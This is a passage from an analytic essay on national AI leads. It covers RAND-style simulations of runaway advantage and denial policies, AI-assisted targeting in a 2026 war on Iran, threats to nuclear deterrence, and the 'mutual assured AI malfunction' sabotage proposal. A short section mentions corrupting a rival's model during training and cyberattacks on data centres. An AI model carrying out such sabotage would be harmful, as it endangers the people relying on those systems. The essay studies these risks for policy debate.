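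Sytsma explains that the policies mostly act on hardware and deployment, while the explosion happens in the research. But the result also depends on how he defined "strong". His strongest denial lowers the technology term, a, by 0.06, but he drew values for that term as high as 0.5. So denial can turn the term negative only if the explosion was already weak. A policy that stopped the leader's research altogether might work much better, but would be harder to carry out.

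The 92.8% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only about 80 of the 4,000 simulation runs, the ones in which a gap became enormous without an intelligence explosion.

Acting earlier helps most where denial is weakest. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if the follower intervened well before the gap reached fivefold, but its effect fell quickly with later intervention. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well at a fivefold gap as it did earlier, while medium and weak denial became less effective the longer the follower waited.

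Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. That fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one. When there was no explosion, strong denial at the fivefold point prevented three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial. Even early action against an explosion failed about three times out of four.

### Why the results are not a forecast

The share of runs in which the leader pulls away depends heavily on the values Sytsma sampled. He drew the technology term evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so progress reinforces itself in the 62.5% of the range that is positive. If he had capped the range at zero, no run would have had an intelligence explosion, and far fewer would have reached a hundredfold gap.

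The upper limit of 0.50 is also partly a guess. Sytsma took the software progress that Eth and Davidson had measured and assumed automation would make it four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of AI technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after rivals copied the rest. This gives 0.53, which he rounded down. If only a tenth remained, the result would be 0.21.

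The other ranges favour divergence too. β and ρ each range from 0 to 1, and there is no evidence of where in that range the real values lie. Even when gaps shrink as fast as Sytsma allowed, about 65% of possible pairs of β and ρ are strong enough to start the flywheel if hardware is plentiful. The simulations help identify which conditions lead to dominance, but they can't show how likely those conditions are, and Sytsma says the results are not forecasts.

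The measured gaps between real models look more like the cases where nobody pulls away. If AI improves at a steady rate, an average lag that stays just under five months means the technology gap neither grows nor shrinks. But nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so this is weak evidence about what would happen once someone does. Closed models could also be pulling ahead in private.

Sytsma's assumptions about AI could shift the results in either direction. In the main version, AI can replace human labour completely, which probably makes its economic effects arrive sooner. A separate calculation suggests that relaxing this assumption would not rule out a decisive advantage. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems always remain under their owners' control, and that the same equations apply however large the gap becomes. But copying might become more attractive as the follower falls further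 behind, in which case the gap could stop growing at some very large size instead of widening forever.

The model's most important omission for the question of balancing is that it has no alliances and no response by courts, parliaments or other institutions. The follower can restrict the leader, but only on its own. Suppose the leader pulls away at the steady rate that produces a hundredfold gap in 20 years. After seven years it would have five times the follower's income, and would only just have drawn level with five such followers who pooled their economies. The coalition would gain seven years, but it would still fall behind unless it used that time to slow the leader down or speed up its own growth.

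The leader in Sytsma's model doesn't retaliate either. The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 was a denial policy, and it helped persuade Japan to attack before its position got worse. A country that lost access to chips just as it was pulling ahead might also decide to act while it still could. Sytsma's results support restricting the leader early, but doing so would carry a risk that the simulations don't include.

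Another option is to prevent a large lead. Kokotajlo now supports this, and *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his proposal for an international agreement that would let several companies in different countries reach similar levels of capability. No government would then have to stop a leader that was already far ahead. But more companies would have dangerous AI, so the agreement would need to control how they used it.

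A decisive economic advantage does not necessarily give a country control over others, as Sytsma himself points out. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's income could not compete with it in AI, but might still deter an attack if it had nuclear weapons.

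## AI in war, nuclear deterrence and plans to stop a rival in time

AI leads have lasted only months so far, but that could be long enough to win a war before the other side adapts. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is an early test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from an AI-enabled system, but the war had still not ended in early December.

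### A thousand targets in a day

The software company Palantir built most of the Maven Smart System, which American commanders used to choose and assign targets. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what American forces could have managed before they had the system.

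Staff used to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Maven's image-recognition software now marks possible targets, and people check them. The system then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit each one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000.

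The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites. That is an average of about 340 a day. The first day's rate was three times as high, probably because planners had chosen many of the first targets before the war. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI was helping American leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", the same goal John Boyd had described.

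### The school at Minab

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026) puts it at 123. The building had previously belonged to a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that nobody had adequately updated the military's record after the site changed.

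People still dispute how far AI was to blame for the Iran school strike. American officials quoted in the press have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). An official investigation began in March but had published no findings by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had held up a related intelligence review.

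An out-of-date record can mislead people without any AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies what the military already does.

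Careful checking was possible despite the pace of the strikes. Spending an extra half-hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Maven had saved far more labour than that. Lewis says armed forces don't get AI tools that help prevent civilian deaths because they rarely ask for them.

### Did the speed consolidate anything?

Iran kept fighting after attacks on the first day killed its leader, Khamenei, and many of its commanders. Such losses ought to slow a country's response as much as any attack could. Khamenei's son took over, and Iran attacked American bases in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. The United States blockaded Iran's ports in response.

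By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor. Faster targeting could add little by then, because American forces had hit most of their planned targets and Iran's government had not given in. The two countries signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled in late November. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) had earlier described two major diplomatic efforts that paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement.

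On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships through the strait in recent months, so Iran has not closed it completely. President Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that the United States needs neither a deal nor more strikes. He may be right, but a blockade takes months to work, and Maven's speed does little to shorten that time.

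The United States has therefore not consolidated its early gains. Germany was able to consolidate its gains in France in 1940 because a new French government asked for terms, which Iran's leaders have refused to do. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But the war might have gone worse for the United States without Maven. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how well the system had performed.

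### What a few years' lead might be worth

Iran's survival doesn't show that a larger lead in AI would fail too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be decisive even between great powers.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a 20-to-30-year lead in technologies such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a short lead would give as large an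 advantage as a long one did then.

By Kokotajlo's arithmetic, a three-year lead would match the technological gap in the Gulf War if progress were ten times as fast as usual, but a one-year lead would be enough only if progress were at least 20 times as fast. At ten times the usual pace, the measured gaps between today's best open and closed models would equal about two and a half to six years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion is fast enough.

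Winning the Gulf War was also easier than dominating a great power would be. The coalition wanted only to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, and it bombed them for 38 days before the ground war. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

Weisiger thinks an advanced enemy would limit the gains from speed. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting over roads. A weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's first target, so an army that relied on AI would keep losing expensive equipment. It could advance only as fast as its factories replaced the losses. Even a complete military victory might not make the defeated country obey, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

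Aschenbrenner can answer the objection about resupply, because he expects robots to run factories and build billions of drones. Weisiger's point about countermeasures also assumes that the other side has time to develop them. An army that needs six months to counter a new weapon can keep up if one arrives every year, but not if one arrives every month. The political objection is harder to answer with better technology, and the war on Iran has so far supported it.

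### Finding every nuclear weapon

Great powers also have nuclear weapons. A state with a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack, can deter a much stronger enemy. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, ten times the gap that RAND's simulations treated as decisive, but they have had little success forcing North Korea to do anything it strongly opposes.

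Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence too, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also warns that a large AI lead could threaten deterrence, and that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

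Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they described what an attacker would have to do.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean is getting noisier as shipping increases. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for surface wakes. But defenders can jam the sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads.

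Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or beneath cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, since it can sift huge numbers of satellite images. It would only need to find each truck's approximate location, because an attacker could use nuclear weapons to destroy everything in a small area. But the defences are often cheap, and a country with much weaker AI can still hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers or make its trucks drive faster.

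An attacker could instead try to cut the command networks that carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. States protect these networks heavily, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Even cutting the networks might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for use if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate if its leaders were dead.

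Missile defence has a similar problem with leftovers. If it stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads, ten would still get through.

A rough calculation shows how accurate an attack would have to be. Suppose an enemy has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker's chance of destroying each one doesn't depend on whether the others are destroyed.

| Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines and 100 launchers |
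|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker would run a one-in-ten risk that something survived. In reality the chances would not be independent, since a decoy that fools the AI once may fool it repeatedly. The attacker also could not test the whole plan beforehand, a point the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He adds that even a country with perfect missile defences would still have to worry about bombs smuggled into its cities.

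Most academic specialists hold that an attacker still faces catastrophe if 10% of the enemy's nuclear arsenal survives. But the US government has long thought that limiting the damage is still worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On that view, AI that found most of an enemy's weapons would make American threats more believable.

### Two speeds, and what a rival can see

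Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. If it does, that country's nuclear weapons are vulnerable for a time. This is the same race as the one between consolidation and the response lag.

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States was never close to being able to destroy all the Soviet submarines at once.

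AI could make such windows open faster. Winter-Levy cites researcher Tom Stefanick's estimate that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. At that rate, 20 years of progress would take two. By 2040 the science would be about 50 years beyond the level planners had expected by the time the newest American submarines retire. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors.

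Rivals would see a navy doing that. A huge missile defence system would take a country years to build, and rivals could watch the work and prepare countermeasures in that time.

Opponents might not notice an advance in how a country processes intelligence. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If better AI began to find China's mobile missile launchers in that material, there would be no outward sign. China might learn of the advance late or never, and so would not know to hide its launchers better.

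Even then, a president would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. Armed forces take much longer to change their plans and procedures than a laboratory takes to improve a model. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. I therefore think a successful surprise strike is unlikely in the next few years, but a country that fears one may still do something dangerous, such as letting junior officers launch missiles without further orders, which would raise the risk of an accidental war.

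### Why a fast rise can bring an early attack

A country that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because American shipyards were building a fleet that would soon far outmatch its own. The political scientist Robert Powell concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that war becomes likely when the coming shift in power is larger than the total losses from fighting.

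Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The declining country has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance next year, and a war would cost each side 10. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the declining country. Next year, the rising country could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it would not accept less than 60 in a settlement, which would leave at most 40 for the declining country. The declining country therefore does better by attacking now, because waiting would reduce its expected gain from a war by 30, which is more than the two sides' combined war costs of 20.

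If a war cost each side 20 instead, fighting now would be worth 40, while a settlement next year could be worth up to 50, so the two countries could stay at peace. In the first case, a commitment problem prevents peace because the rising country can't credibly promise to leave its rival more than 50 next year.

The speed of the shift matters because Powell compares one round of bargaining with the next. If the same 30 points shifted over ten years, the declining country would lose three points a year. That is much less than what a war would destroy, so the country would do better to accept slightly worse terms each year than to fight.

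Nuclear weapons normally prevent such wars by making them far more harmful than any shift in power. But a country that expected to lose its second-strike capability would have to act while it still had it. If an AI lead seemed about to neutralise nuclear weapons, the danger could therefore be greatest shortly before it did.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that the declining country often can't tell whether a shift is coming. If it could see its rival start a weapons programme, and attacking would be worthwhile, the threat of attack should stop the programme. If the rival can hide the programme, it may be tempted to try, and the declining country may attack on suspicion alone. Suppose an attack means a loss of 10 for the attacker but prevents a loss of 50 if the programme exists. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists is above 20%,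 so up to four in five attacks could be mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of suspected weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

Sarah Kreps makes a related argument in the 2025 collection. She thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AI reaches human level, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that the race is dangerous because competitors neglect safety. Openness would help whether Kreps or Brundage is right, but a country about to pull ahead has a strong reason to hide its progress.

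### A threat of sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of an early attack to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone. They would first sabotage its AI projects with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its data centres or power stations. Each country would hold back because it expected the others to act. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

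The plan depends on acting early, before a leader can defend itself or strike back with much better weapons. RAND's simulations also suggest that late action against an intelligence explosion usually fails, though they covered trade restrictions and not sabotage.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China responding. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are personal guesses, but the breakdown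 shows that the plan can fail at any of three steps.

### Would anyone see the moment to act?

A nuclear missile launch is a clear event, but an AI project may never have an equally clear moment when it becomes intolerable to rivals. Even the most obvious candidate, the point at which AI starts to improve itself, may be hard to date, since AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research and no single day marked the change. The leader could also use salami tactics, adding a few chips and making its training runs slightly larger each month.

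Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down over a NATO country, but it would probably take more risks if it knew nothing would happen. China could also make its limits clearer over time, starting with small cyberattacks and stopping if the Americans slowed down.

China would also need to know what was happening inside American companies. It probably has good spies there, and Delaney expects that a takeoff lasting months or years would give it time to react. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so the government might draw the wrong conclusion from accurate information, as Gamelin did in 1940.

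The threat works only if rivals can see into each other's projects and damage them. Delaney notes that a supporter of the plan might therefore oppose the strongest security for AI companies and want data centres far from towns, where an attack would kill fewer people. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the strongest security because he expects China to steal whatever American companies fail to protect. Weak security would also help criminals, who are not part of the bargain between rivals.

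### Would sabotage work, and would it stay small?

Advanced AI depends on large data centres that are easy to find, so sabotage could probably cause some delay. An attacker might also corrupt a model during training, or claim to have done so, and leave its owner afraid to use it for anything important. The leader could respond by building underground or spreading its training over many sites, but that would take time and money.

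A six-month delay would be as long as most of the gaps researchers have measured between American and Chinese models, so it might let China catch up, but it would not stop either country. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching.

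To keep a rival back for years, a country would have to attack repeatedly or move on to bombs. Data centres also run banks, hospitals and military systems, so the United States might see an attack on them as the start of a war. China would have to fear that response before acting. Supporters of the plan reply that China could start with attacks too small to justify a war, and that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China.

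In Powell's terms, small, deniable attacks reduce the cost of acting early. That makes the threat more believable but also makes attacks on mere suspicion more likely. The victim may not know who attacked it, or whether a failed training run was an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that this makes covert attacks hard to deter with threats of punishment.

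The largest doubt about sabotage is whether China would need it. If Winter-Levy and Fearon are right that nuclear deterrence will survive, China could fall far behind in AI without fearing conquest, and would have little reason to risk a war over the gap. It could also expect to catch up, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones. The case for sabotage is strong only if China's leaders believe that a short lead could let the United States defeat their nuclear deterrent, and they might believe this even if it were false. Lalwani therefore urges governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that one country must get first.

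### Talking before attacking

Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to back down if China agreed to slow its AI development too. Such an agreement would also be better than repeated sabotage, but each side would want proof that the other was keeping to it.

The two governments have taken only small steps so far. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

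An incident channel could help if a data centre failed and its owners suspected sabotage, because the two governments could talk before either retaliated. That would remove one delay from a crisis. But China would not learn through the channel whether an American company was close to superintelligence, and a government that had carried out an attack could deny it.

Inspections would give better evidence. Brundage points out that a chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, and that few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could therefore try to account for how a country used most of its computing power, and treat any large unexplained amount as a warning. They would have more trouble telling military uses from civilian ones. Past arms-control agreements with inspections took years to research and negotiate, so Brundage wants governments to start now.
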